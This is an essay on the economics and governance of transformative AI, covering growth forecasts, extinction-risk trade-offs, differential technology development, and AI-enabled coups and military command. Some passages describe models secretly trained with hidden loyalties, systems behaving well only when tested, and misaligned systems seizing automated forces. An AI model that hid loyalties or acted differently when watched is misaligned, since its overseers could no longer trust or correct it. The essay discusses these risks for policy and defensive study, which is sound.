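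In 2025, the computing power available for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and each unit of it could run about ten times as many copies of an equally capable model as the year before. Together, these trends imply that the AI workforce was growing about 25-fold a year, compared with about 4 per cent a year for human research effort.

They then use a model like Jones's, with its two kinds of diminishing returns, to work out how much research effort it would take to make a century of progress in a decade. In this model, effort would have to rise 600-fold over the ten years, nearly doubling every year. By comparison, growth of 4 per cent a year would multiply research effort about 50-fold over a full century. Making the same progress in a decade takes a larger increase because there is less time and more of the researchers work in parallel.

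To allow for physical experiments and equipment, Moorhouse and MacAskill round the 600 up to 1,000 and multiply by ten, so that effort has to grow 10,000-fold. Even their conservative scenario exceeds that. It assumes that training runs stop growing, that AI doesn't speed up its own improvement and that other trends slow by about 30 per cent. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over the decade, which is 1,000 times as much as they think necessary. (They later give the conservative figure as ten billion, but its components multiply to ten million.)

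The margin is so large that the exact growth rates hardly matter. The allowance for experiments matters much more. It multiplies the required amount of thinking by ten, a factor that is a judgement, and it doesn't account for bottlenecks. Under the bottleneck formula, research can't go ten times as fast if more than a tenth of the work keeps its old pace. Extra thinking by AI researchers can bring the pace closer to the limit set by that slower work, but not past it.

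Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that researchers with almost unlimited AI help could design far better experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. They add that people whose desk jobs AI had taken over could run more experiments until robots replaced them too. They also argue that overall progress is an average across fields, so the slowest field doesn't determine it. If half of all fields made no progress, the other half could make up for it by progressing 20 times as fast.

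That last reply makes the estimate more plausible but less informative. Two centuries of progress in mathematics and none in medicine might average out to a century, but they would change the economy very differently from the last hundred years. The essay gives good reason to expect that if AI reaches parity with human researchers, fields that depend mostly on thinking will progress very fast. It is far less clear how much faster the whole economy would grow.

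### Why the effects might be much smaller

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects AI to add very little to productivity. According to Orange Pill Wiki's *The Economics of Transformative AI*, he estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by 0.53 to 0.66 per cent over a decade. An economy whose productivity grows by 1 per cent a year gains that much in six to eight months.

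Acemoglu's estimate doesn't directly contradict Moorhouse and MacAskill's claim about a century of progress in a decade. They describe what happens after AI matches human researchers, which might not occur within the ten years Acemoglu's estimate covers. Someone who expects AI to reach that level in 2040 could accept both figures.

Firms' experience so far is closer to Acemoglu's view. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. But on average they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, more than twice Acemoglu's figure for a decade. These expectations suggest that his estimate may soon look low even without explosive growth, although executives' guesses about their own firms do not measure total factor productivity.

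Cunningham and his co-authors looked at AI companies, where any explosion would probably begin. They wanted to know whether AI progress could speed up without any growth in staff or chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. It requires that

return to research effort × response of research effort to AI capabilities × response of capabilities to better algorithms > 1.

The first factor is set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year. The measure of capabilities is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The third factor is about 6.5, which means that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index. The second factor must then be at least 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive.

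They found almost no direct evidence on that factor, so they made a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI didn't clearly help engineers. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out at about 9 per cent a point, compounded. On this estimate, doubling the efficiency of algorithms would raise research productivity by nearly 50 per cent, but productivity would have to double for the acceleration to sustain itself.

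The true return may have been lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because labour is only one input to research. But it seems to be rising, and an average over a year and a half can hide a recent jump. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

The result also depends heavily on the first factor. Cunningham and his co-authors assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but one of the estimates they review is tenfold. Using the tenfold estimate and changing nothing else lowers the threshold from 15 to about 7 per cent a point, below the estimated 9 per cent. If research effort has been growing faster than they assume, the threshold rises again. Two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" in *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026),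 a note published by METR, which measures AI capabilities, and add that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Even if AI companies passed the threshold, the rest of the economy might not speed up. AI could become much better at tasks that a computer can check, such as making code run faster, but remain mediocre at work that requires judgement. Some of the gains would also run out. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can run at most twice as fast on that chip.

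### Observations that would separate the forecasts

| Observation | Result that favours explosive growth | Result that favours modest growth |
|---|---|---|
| Research teams receive newer or older AI models at random | Each extra point on the index adds 15 per cent or more to their output | The gain stays well below 15 per cent |
| A company adds AI researchers but no chips for experiments | Progress speeds up almost in proportion | Progress hardly changes |
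| Productivity in fields that depend on physical work | It rises soon after fields that depend on thinking speed up | Gains stay in software and mathematics |
| Long-term interest rates | They rise sharply without another clear cause | They stay within their usual range |

The first two tests concern the start of an explosion, so they could give a warning some years before growth statistics did. They are also the hardest for outsiders to run, so Cunningham and his co-authors have listed data that AI companies could safely publish, such as how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. They also suggest that, instead of running an experiment, companies could ask their managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve little, computing power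 is the bottleneck.

The 2024 draft includes interest rates among its indicators because they reflect what people expect. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has less reason to save now, and a firm that expects a boom wants to borrow, so rates should rise before growth does. But this evidence is weaker because investors may be wrong and government borrowing can also raise rates.

Official growth figures may also understate what AI produces. Diane Coyle and John Poquiz argued in their paper for the Stanford conference that gross domestic product misses much of this output, including services that people use for free. Modest measured growth would therefore be evidence against an explosion, but the benefits of AI could still be large. Growth of 30 per cent would be unmistakable, but by then it would be too late to prepare.

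### Labour's share and the owners of AI

If a machine can do a worker's job, competition tends to push the worker's wage down towards the cost of the machine. Pascual Restrepo's conference paper extended this idea to a whole economy with AI as capable as humans, and found that wages may converge to the cost of the computing power needed to replicate people's skills. Agrawal and colleagues summarise the result as labour's share of income approaching zero, even if people still have some economic role.

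This can happen without workers becoming poorer. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of output and workers receive 60. If output rises a hundredfold while total wages stay the same, workers receive 60 units out of 10,000, or 0.6 per cent. They can buy as much as before, but the owners of chips, robots, land and AI models receive almost everything else.

Longtermists have a particular reason to care about labour's share of income as well as the level of wages. Today a person born without property can earn enough to overtake someone who inherited it, but hardly anyone could if wages made up less than 1 per cent of all income. Those who owned the machines at the start could reinvest their profits and pass them on, so the initial division of ownership might last for a very long time.

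Who receives the gains from AI could also affect who governs. States now depend on workers, who pay taxes on their wages and can go on strike. A government that received nearly all its revenue from a few AI companies would have less reason to listen to anyone else, even if nobody seized power by force. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors also warn in the 2024 draft that concentrated wealth often leads to concentrated political power. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could know as much as all the people in a market, each with their own local knowledge. In a conference paper, Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig suggest that if AI can collect and process that knowledge, central control might become more efficient than markets. It would then matter a great deal who controlled the AI.

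These outcomes are not inevitable. Governments could tax capital instead of wages, or give every citizen a stake in AI companies. Some jobs may also survive because customers want a person to do them. Bottlenecks would help too, because people who can do necessary work that machines can't will be scarce and well paid. Tasks that are hard to automate therefore tend to both slow growth and protect wages, at least while enough people can do them. The forecasts of explosive growth and of a collapse in labour's share are likely to be right or wrong together, so evidence about bottlenecks would help to assess both.

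A longtermist would rank questions about distribution differently from most labour economists. Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre identified 7.2 million American workers, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, who are highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to adapt. Helping them is urgent for anyone who cares about people alive today, but their difficulties may not affect the distant future much. Rules about who may own AI systems, and how states tax them, could affect the future for centuries. The chance to set those rules may also pass early, because owners will resist more effectively once they are rich. Ownership is therefore worth studying before labour's share of income starts to fall, even for someone who thinks a collapse is unlikely.

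### The "We Must Act Now" statement

In July 2026, many economists who disagree about growth forecasts signed the same short statement. Brynjolfsson, Agrawal, Korinek and Cunningham organised it, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced it on 13 July with more than 200 signatures, including 16 from Nobel laureates.

According to the statement, AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years. This could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, with risks such as large-scale job losses and opportunities such as much higher living standards. The signatories therefore want their own profession, governments and the technology industry to start work immediately, both on studying how such AI would change the economy and on creating institutions that steer it towards complementing people.

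The signatories were unusually varied. The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare* (2026) names Acemoglu, Joseph Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and Ben Bernanke among them. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) put the number at nearly 2,000 by 15 July, including well-known names from the political left and right, former officials and technology executives. Some had a stake in the subject. The chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic signed, and Korinek was on leave from his university to work at Anthropic.

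Acemoglu's signature is the most informative, since he has long been sceptical of claims that AI will greatly raise productivity. Lichtenberg (2026), in *We are driving in the fog*, notes that recent advances had made Acemoglu more worried about near-term disruption. But he could sign without giving up his low estimate of the productivity gains. The statement is about what AI "may" and "could" do, so even an economist who saw a 5 per cent chance of a transformation could agree with it. A month earlier, in a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists described in beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), eight had expected AI to cause no net change in jobs, five a net loss and three a net gain.

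The signatures are therefore weak evidence that explosive growth is coming. They are better evidence that economists think they know too little, although people who study a subject often want more research on it. Even basic measurements are disputed. The week before, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of how exposed jobs are to AI and found that they differed most for the jobs people consider most at risk, such as telemarketing and tax preparation.

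The signatories did not agree on what to do. Acemoglu wants to redirect AI so that it benefits workers, which assumes that somebody can choose what kind of AI companies build. If AI will replace most labour regardless of such choices, it would be more useful to work out how to tax and share its profits. The statement also gives no growth forecast, no date and no order in which to study its questions, so an economist who wants to act on it still has to decide whether to measure bottlenecks, design a tax or study who should own the machines.

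## Technology: the speed and order of invention

If AI makes research much faster, a cure for a common cancer and a cheap way to build a deadly virus might both arrive decades early. Someone who wants civilisation to last has to consider how fast technology should advance overall and, separately, which technologies should come first. She could care very little whether all research speeds up by a tenth, but a great deal whether a reliable way to detect the virus arrives before the means to build it.

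### A year gained or a future lost

Economists have good reason to value faster progress, because even a slightly higher growth rate makes people much richer within a few generations, but the gain is small on the timescales that longtermists consider. Suppose civilisation could last for the billion years in which the Earth stays habitable, and living standards will eventually reach the highest level that technology allows. If every invention arrives a year sooner, people gain at most about one extra year at that level, whereas reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point gains ten million years in expectation. Bostrom made a similar comparison in his 2003 paper on delayed technology.

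The conclusion holds even under much gloomier assumptions about how long humanity will last. In Thorstad's model with a constant risk of 20 per cent per century, removing one percentage point of this century's risk is worth about five years, still more than the one year gained from a general speed-up. But the comparison treats speed and risk as unrelated, and faster work on AI might increase both growth and the risk of extinction.

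### How much risk to accept for growth

Charles Jones, whose 1995 growth model economists now use to study intelligence explosions, examines this trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023). In his simplest model, society uses advanced AI for some number of years and then stops. Until it stops, consumption per person grows by 10 per cent a year, and each year brings a 1 per cent risk that everyone dies. If people survive, they keep the higher consumption for ever. Society should continue as long as

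yearly risk of extinction × value of a year of life ≤ yearly growth,

where the value of a year of life is a multiple of a year's consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 in the United States today, since a year of life there is worth around $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. At the start, another year of AI therefore costs the equivalent of 6 per cent of consumption and brings 10 per cent. As people grow richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them, and society should stop once it is worth ten years' consumption.

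How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under log utility, a common assumption in economics, doubling a person's consumption halves the benefit of an extra pound. If consumption has grown by a factor *c*, a year of life is then worth 6 + ln *c*, which reaches 10 when *c* is about 55. At 10 per cent a year, compounded continuously, that takes 40 years. The chance that everyone dies in that time is

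1 − e^(−0.01 × 40) ≈ 0.33.

On these assumptions, the best policy is to accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in exchange for a 55-fold rise in consumption.

Economists use γ to measure how quickly extra consumption loses value as consumption rises. Log utility corresponds to a γ of 1. If γ is 2, a year of life is worth 7*c* − 1, where *c* is consumption relative to its starting level. This value reaches 10 after consumption has grown by only 57 per cent.

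| γ | Benefit of an extra pound after consumption doubles | Years of AI use | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One half | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | One quarter | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | One eighth | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, society should never start using AI, for any value of γ in the table, because the first year would bring a loss of 12 per cent and a gain of only 10. Jones admits that he made up both risk figures. Under log utility, the choice between 40 years of AI and none depends on whether the risk is 1 or 2 per cent, which nobody can measure, so better estimates would be very valuable. If γ is 2 or 3, they would change the decision much less, since society should use AI for only a few years even at 1 per cent.

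Jones's second model treats extinction as a one-off risk when people adopt AI, and assumes that consumption would grow by 2 per cent a year without it. If γ is 2, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9 per cent for growth of 10 per cent a year. It should accept only 7.1 per cent even for immediate infinite consumption, because unlimited wealth would make a year of life only a sixth better than it is today. The acceptable risk rises much more, to 29 per cent for 10 per cent growth, if AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100.

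In the simple model, the number of future people doesn't affect the acceptable risk, because all of them share both the danger and the higher consumption. That holds only if stopping AI leaves everyone poorer for ever. In the second model, people become rich without AI, just more slowly, and the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the planner gives more weight to the future. But if AI also halves the death rate, the result reverses, and Jones finds that a planner who hardly discounts the future should accept a risk of about 90 per cent. This is partly because he keeps the birth rate constant, so the population grows permanently faster when people live longer. With a fixed number of births each year, doubling lifespans would justify a risk of up to 50 per cent.

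Neither figure is a good guide for longtermists, because both compare adopting AI now with never adopting it. If people could have the same long lives at much lower risk by waiting twenty years, the delay would take away twenty years of benefits, which is very little compared with a long future but a great deal to someone who would die in the meantime. Jones notes that he leaves out safety research and the option of delay. A forum post, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, adds the option of a pause. After correcting an error in the code in 2025, its author found that pausing was the best choice in some cases.

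### Whether faster progress can be safer

Jones assumes that a world without advanced AI carries no risk of extinction. If it does carry some risk, slow research can be dangerous too. Suppose that at the present pace of research, people will be able to design deadly viruses in 6 years and stop any outbreak in 12, and that each year in between brings a 1 per cent risk of extinction. The total risk is about 6 per cent. If all research goes twice as fast, the dangerous period begins after 3 years and ends after 6, and the total risk falls to about 3 per cent.

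*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes this argument in general form. In its basic model, each level of technology has its own yearly risk, and the total risk is the sum, over all levels, of that yearly risk times the years spent at the level. If the yearly risk never falls towards zero, extinction is eventually certain at any speed of progress. If it does fall, faster progress brings safety sooner. Stopping permanently is the worst choice, because people would then live with the dangers of one level forever. Going back to the technology of 1924 would not help either, because humanity would have to go through the nuclear stand-offs of the last century again.

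They explain why the risk might fall with the idea behind Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, that richer societies spend more on safety. The risk first rises with technology and then declines, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Humanity has a chance of lasting indefinitely in this model only if γ is above 1 and spending all extra income on safety would reduce the risk.

According to a summary of *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad objected that the danger in the 2020 model came from consumption. In the new version it comes from technology itself, which largely meets the objection. But the condition about spending still assumes that enough money can make any invention safe, which may not be true of superintelligent AI.

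Even when faster technological progress improves humanity's chance of survival, the effect may be small. Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate a world with a present existential risk of about 0.1 per cent a year and a 65 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely. A sudden ten-year leap in all technology raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points, because it removes only the risk from the ten years skipped. Halving the risk over the same ten years, with no change in the speed of progress, would raise it by about half as much.

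The acceleration also has to be balanced. Suppose AI cuts the time needed to design viruses from 6 years to 3, but doctors and officials still need 12 years to build their defences. The dangerous period then lasts 9 years instead of 6, so faster research has made the world less safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves give an extreme example, in which protection improves over time regardless of technology and a big enough acceleration reduces the chance of long-term survival to zero. AI seems likely to cause an unbalanced acceleration, since it speeds up thinking more than it speeds up construction, clinical trials or legislation.

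The effect of speed also depends on whether the danger comes from having a technology or from introducing it. If every new invention carries the same risk whenever it appears, a faster pace brings the risk forward without changing the total. If introducing several at once is riskier than introducing them one at a time, a faster pace increases the total. Good policy can offset some of this risk. For example, monitoring waste water for new diseases reduces the risk from any number of laboratories at once, whereas safety equipment has to be installed in each one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their model gives too much weight to protections that work like monitoring.

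The most serious doubt concerns policy, because greater wealth does not make people safer if rivalry prevents them from spending it on safety. A commenter on the 2019 forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argued that fear of conquest can drive countries to build dangerous weapons however rich they are. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, similarly find that when a market is above a critical size, firms keep racing towards AGI even though they expect to lose by reaching it.

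Aschenbrenner wrote in *The Risks of Stagnation* that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". The revised *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) is more cautious and explicitly does not oppose regulating risky technologies. It concludes that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may easily be high. This is a strong argument against halting all invention, but it gives much less support to speeding up AI, because AI could introduce new dangers faster than people can build defences against them.

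### Changing the order

In the virus example, doubling the speed of all research removed three percentage points of risk. Bringing the defences alone forward by three years would remove just as much. If the defences came first, there would be no dangerous period. Changing the order of two technologies also takes far fewer resources than speeding up all of science.

Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Bostrom proposed it in his 2002 analysis of extinction scenarios. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues turned it into advice for governments, companies and philanthropists that fund research. Their advice concerns relative timing, so a funder can follow it by delaying a dangerous technology or by advancing a protective one or a safer substitute. Their precedent is low-emission energy,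 where governments that supported solar power reduced the harm from coal without having to make coal plants safer.

To use the principle, funders have to predict what a technology will do and be able to change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible. Energy was a fairly easy case because people already knew what coal and solar panels did, but basic science is much harder because its uses may not appear for decades. The principle is most useful for technologies close to completion, whose likely uses are clear.

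Protective work can also speed up the danger. If a project brings both the virus and its detector forward by a year, the gap between them stays the same. And if a company was going to sell the detector anyway, a grant may achieve nothing. A funder should therefore ask how much shorter the gap would be with the grant than without it. Longtermists have proposed four kinds of work where funding might shorten the gap.

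### Alignment research

Alignment research protects against the technology that longtermists fear most, but the economic case for it does not depend on valuing the distant future. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from what people pay to avoid smaller risks of death. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 per cent risk is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of output per head. Spread over twenty years, that amount could justify spending 5 per cent of national output annually. In most of the cases Jones models, spending at least 1 per cent is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight.

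But the right amount depends on how much safety the money buys, and nobody has measured this. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows how much this matters in a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's guesses. These include a 75 per cent chance that people lose control of AI if companies go at full speed from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts, which would take 18 months. Gan imagines a regulator who wants to cap the monthly risk at roughly 1 per cent and can accept a year's delay, which gives researchers 30 months.

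Without protection, the final system would be 57 times more dangerous than the cap allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. With all the company's computing power going to safety research, each halving takes about three months, and the whole process takes 17 months. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep to both the cap and the 30-month deadline. If safety research achieves nothing, stretching development over the 30 months by limiting research raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people spend longer with dangerous systems.

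Gan stresses that these figures are judgements. Even so, they give good reason to study how much each alignment method reduces the danger and whether it will still work on more capable systems. The answers would help a regulator decide whether a delay is worthwhile.

The main argument against alignment research is that it can speed up AI. Training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as safety research, and it later helped turn chatbots into popular products. Companies also have a commercial reason to pay for this work, since customers don't want a model that ignores instructions. The argument is a good reason to choose topics carefully. A longtermist funder could leave instruction-following to the companies and support work that customers wouldn't notice, such as finding out whether a system behaves well only when it is being tested. These two kinds of work can be hard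 to tell apart in practice, because the same experiment may make a model both safer and more capable.

### Pathogen detection and protective equipment

If cases of a new disease double every four days, health officials who discover the outbreak 20 days sooner will find it at one thirty-second of the size. Monitoring wastewater could give this early warning. Well-fitting masks and air filters let doctors and power-station workers keep working while scientists develop a vaccine. Masks and filters work against airborne germs that nobody has identified yet, so people do not have to predict which virus an attacker will choose.

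Markets are unlikely to supply enough early warning of pandemics or enough masks. Everyone benefits from an early warning, including those who didn't pay for it, and few people buy masks between pandemics. Philanthropic or government money is therefore more likely to make a difference here than it would be for a profitable drug.

Some biological research is harder to justify. To test whether a detector catches altered viruses, scientists might have to design some, and a list of sequences that the detector misses would be useful to an attacker. Protection can also encourage aggression, since a state that could shield its own soldiers might be more willing to use a biological weapon. These are reasons to favour masks, filters and general monitoring over research into how particular viruses evade defences, since a better air filter, for example, is unlikely to help anyone design a virus.

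Even very good equipment may do little for the far future if ordinary pandemics cannot cause extinction. A longtermist who favours it for the sake of the far future has to believe that an engineered pandemic could cause extinction, or that a less severe one could do lasting damage to civilisation. For anyone who believes neither, the equipment may still be well worth buying for the lives it would save this century.

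### Verifying agreements

States and companies are less likely to promise restraint if they can't check whether their rivals are keeping the same promise. Verification technology would let inspectors check, ideally without seeing the rivals' secrets. Gan's comparison of several proposals shows that how much inspectors would have to observe depends on the rule. To enforce a ban on training new models, inspectors would need to confirm that no computing power goes to training. If a quarter of computing power had to go to safety research, they would also have to tell safety research from ordinary research, which is harder. To enforce a cap on monthly risk, they would have to measure the risk itself, which nobody can do reliably.

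Verification technology is a good candidate for early work because it will have almost no customers until an agreement exists, and by then it may be too late to develop. It could also make possible agreements that governments now dismiss as unenforceable. Whether governments should agree to slow AI down is a question of governance, but engineers can work on ways to verify such an agreement before that question is settled.

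Work on monitoring technology will be wasted if rivals refuse inspection however good the technology is. Monitoring could also be misused. A system that records what every chip is doing would help a repressive government find out who is using AI without permission. Engineers can reduce this danger by measuring only what an agreement requires, for example by confirming that a data centre is running existing models without revealing its users or their questions. A device that can be fooled would be worse than none, because states relying on it might take risks they would otherwise avoid. Independent attempts to defeat a device are therefore as useful as designing it.

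### AI tools for reasoning and coordination

AI might also help people deal with the danger it creates. *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) describes tools that Forethought would like people to build with near-term AI. Some would trace a claim to its source and show how reliable it is. Others would help individuals make decisions they still approve of later, help large groups reach agreement, or help people trust an agreement without giving up their privacy.

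Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) on strategic awareness proposes "ambient superforecasting", in which an official could type a question about the future, as she would into a search engine, and receive a probability as good as a superforecaster's. It also proposes a tool that would let her explore how the world might develop if her government adopted a particular policy.

Unlike detectors and masks, AI forecasting tools could help with dangers nobody has thought of yet. They might also help funders decide which technologies should come first. But banks, consultants and governments will pay well for good forecasts, so AI companies have a strong reason to develop the tools themselves. A grant might make them available only six months sooner, though that could still be very valuable if governments make important decisions about AI in those months.

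Charitable money is likely to make more difference where users won't pay for what society needs. A company may prefer an AI adviser that flatters its managers, and a politician may not want a tool that shows voters where his claims come from. Funders could support public records of AI forecasters' accuracy, and tools that small countries and ordinary citizens can use.

A tool for reaching agreement would work for conspirators and price-fixing cartels as well as for peace negotiators. The title of one Forethought sketch, *Defense favoured coordination design sketches*, suggests a preference for tools that help defenders more than attackers, but it is unclear how a program could tell the two apart. Good forecasts could also help an aggressor decide when to attack, though a forecast available to everyone at least gives him less of an advantage than one only he can see.

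All of these are designs, and a plausible design is weak evidence that people will make better decisions. Testing one would be fairly cheap. A ministry could give a forecasting tool to a random half of its policy teams, ask every team to predict the effects of its own policies over the next year, and see which half was more accurate. If the tool made no difference, funders could spend the money on another technology, such as air filters.

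## Governance: power, agreements and the standing of digital minds

Engineers may be able to build a device that shows whether a data centre is training a new model, but only governments can decide how to respond. Governments can correct most of their mistakes about AI. For example, if a law on AI in hiring treats thousands of applicants unfairly, the next parliament can amend it. But if one minister gains sole control of an army of robots, there may be no later parliament to correct the mistake.

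Under longtermism, decisions that may be hard to reverse take priority. Suppose a bad hiring rule does 10 units of harm a year and lasts five years, while a bad rule about military command does 1 unit a year and lasts 1,000. The hiring rule does 50 units of harm in total, and the military rule does 1,000. But many arrangements that looked permanent have collapsed, so a researcher who calls a decision irreversible should be able to explain what would stop people from reversing it.

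### From Dafoe's agenda to Forethought's

In *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018), the political scientist Allan Dafoe, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, divided the field into three parts. "The technical landscape" covers what AI will be able to do and how soon, "AI politics" covers how companies and states will compete or cooperate over it, and "ideal governance" covers the institutions people would want if they could cooperate. Many of his questions resemble those about nuclear weapons, such as whether rivals in a race would neglect safety and how they could verify an agreement.

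In a 2025 Forethought essay on the intelligence explosion, Moorhouse and MacAskill named ten "grand challenges": AI takeover, highly destructive technologies, concentration of power, lock-in of values, digital minds, space governance, new competitive pressures, damage to public reasoning, the use of sudden abundance, and problems nobody has foreseen. Dafoe had mostly asked how states and companies would behave on the way to advanced AI, whereas more than half of this list concerns what people will have to decide once they have it.

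The topics have since become narrower. Of the twelve items in Forethought's newsletter between 17 October and 18 November 2026, two were about space, two about the concentration of power and one about whether the United States could slow down without unacceptable losses. None of the titles mentioned digital minds. Narrow studies are easier for officials to use, but they go out of date sooner. For example, an estimate of the cost of shooting down rockets depends on this year's launch prices, while Dafoe's question about verification is as useful now as it was in 2018.

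### Whether a small group could seize power

Even dictators need other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government sent tanks into Moscow, but special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building and the coup collapsed within three days.

Advanced AI could remove this obstacle, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They consider AI systems that surpass top human experts at planning, hacking and designing weapons. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with systems that obey only him. A company's leader could secretly train a model to serve her. If that model helped build later ones, it might pass its loyalty on to systems the army bought. Or a few senior people could keep the best systems for themselves and use them to outmanoeuvre everyone else.

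In *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), Stefan Torges estimates that if superintelligence arrives this century and people solve alignment, there is about a 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. If those two conditions together have a 50 per cent chance of being met, the chance that they are met and power becomes this concentrated is about 12 per cent. Torges combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, so the breakdown by route is more useful than the total. Routes that involve only the leaders of an AI company add up to about 8 per cent, because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and stop it. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and an elected head of government joining forces with a leading AI company.

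If this is roughly right, much ordinary AI regulation addresses the smaller part of the danger. Rules that give a government more control over AI companies make a company coup harder but may make a government coup easier.

A good reason to doubt the danger is that courts, opposition parties, rival companies and other states would have AI too, and systems a few months behind the best might be enough to expose a plot. A lead of a few months matters more when progress is faster, so the risk is much greater in an intelligence explosion than in the slow growth that Acemoglu expects.

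Davidson and his co-authors want to keep the lead small by sharing frontier systems among several groups. But a system that could hack to defend a parliament could also hack for a criminal who stole it, so researchers need to find out which abilities are safe to share. Davidson and his co-authors also recommend that AI companies audit their systems for secret loyalties. One team could test such an audit by hiding a loyalty in a model and seeing how often other teams find it. A high success rate would be encouraging, though a real plotter might hide the loyalty better.

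### Who may command automated security forces

One of the most practical questions for anyone worried about coups is who may give orders to automated soldiers and police. As Torges explains in *Single points of failure in military AI command* (2026), human soldiers mostly obey, but they can question an order, delay it or refuse one that is plainly illegal. Replacing them with perfectly obedient machines removes that safeguard. If machines replaced everyone below the top commander, a single hacker, traitor or misaligned system could take over the whole force.

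The danger grows well before that point. Suppose a coup needs the cooperation of ten officers, and each has an 80 per cent chance of cooperating. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten cooperate is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. If automation reduces the number needed to two, the chance is 64 per cent. Real officers watch one another, so their choices are not independent, but having fewer people to win over still helps the plotter.

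The question is already arising, though gradually. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude during Operation Epic Fury, through a system from the software company Palantir. The US Air Force is developing drones that fly as "loyal wingmen" to a single crewed aircraft, replacing pilots who could have hesitated. Torges expects competition between states to push automation up the chain of command. Armed forces also keep equipment for decades, so the rules they write for their first large purchases may still apply when the machines are far more capable.

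Nobody has settled who should write those rules. Savage Minds' *Perilous Surrender*, a critical commentary, describes a dispute in which Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, and it designated the company a "supply-chain risk". Neither position is a good general rule. Letting companies set the limits allows unelected executives to overrule an elected government, while letting the government do whatever it considers lawful leaves that judgment to officials even when they are planning a coup.

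At least four rules are still open, and a study could produce evidence on each.

| Rule to decide | What it could prevent | What a study could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Which orders a system must refuse | A commander using the force against parliament or the courts | How often it refuses lawful orders and obeys unlawful ones |
| How many people must approve a major deployment | One person acting alone | How much time approval takes in exercises |
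| How much of the force one command post or one supplier's model can control | A single hack or hidden loyalty turning the whole force | How much testers control after breaking into one part |
| Who may change a system's instructions | Somebody quietly removing the other safeguards | Whether testers can make a change without anyone noticing |

Under the rule on refusals, the share of refusals that are justified depends on which orders the system may refuse. Suppose it may refuse any order, and one order in 100,000 is part of a coup. If the system always recognises that order but also refuses one lawful order in 1,000 by mistake, then out of 100,000 orders it will refuse about 100 lawful ones and one unlawful one. Commanders would soon learn to override it. Suppose instead that the system may refuse only orders to use force against the country's own institutions, and that one in ten of these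 is unlawful. With the same error rates, out of 1,000 such orders it refuses all 100 unlawful ones and about one lawful one, so nearly every refusal is justified. A study could replace these invented figures by asking military lawyers to grade a system's responses to several thousand realistic orders, including some with false information designed to trick it.

A commentary from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that design is the most important control over a military system, and that a well-designed system may apply the rules of engagement more consistently than a person under pressure. That may be true of battlefield decisions, but in a coup, such a system would give whoever controls its design the power that thousands of soldiers used to share.

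Governments may also fear that these checks would slow their forces in a war. This is a serious objection to requiring several approvals before a missile defence system fires, but it hardly applies to sending armed robots into the capital, where an hour's delay rarely matters. Researchers could therefore start with checks on domestic deployments.

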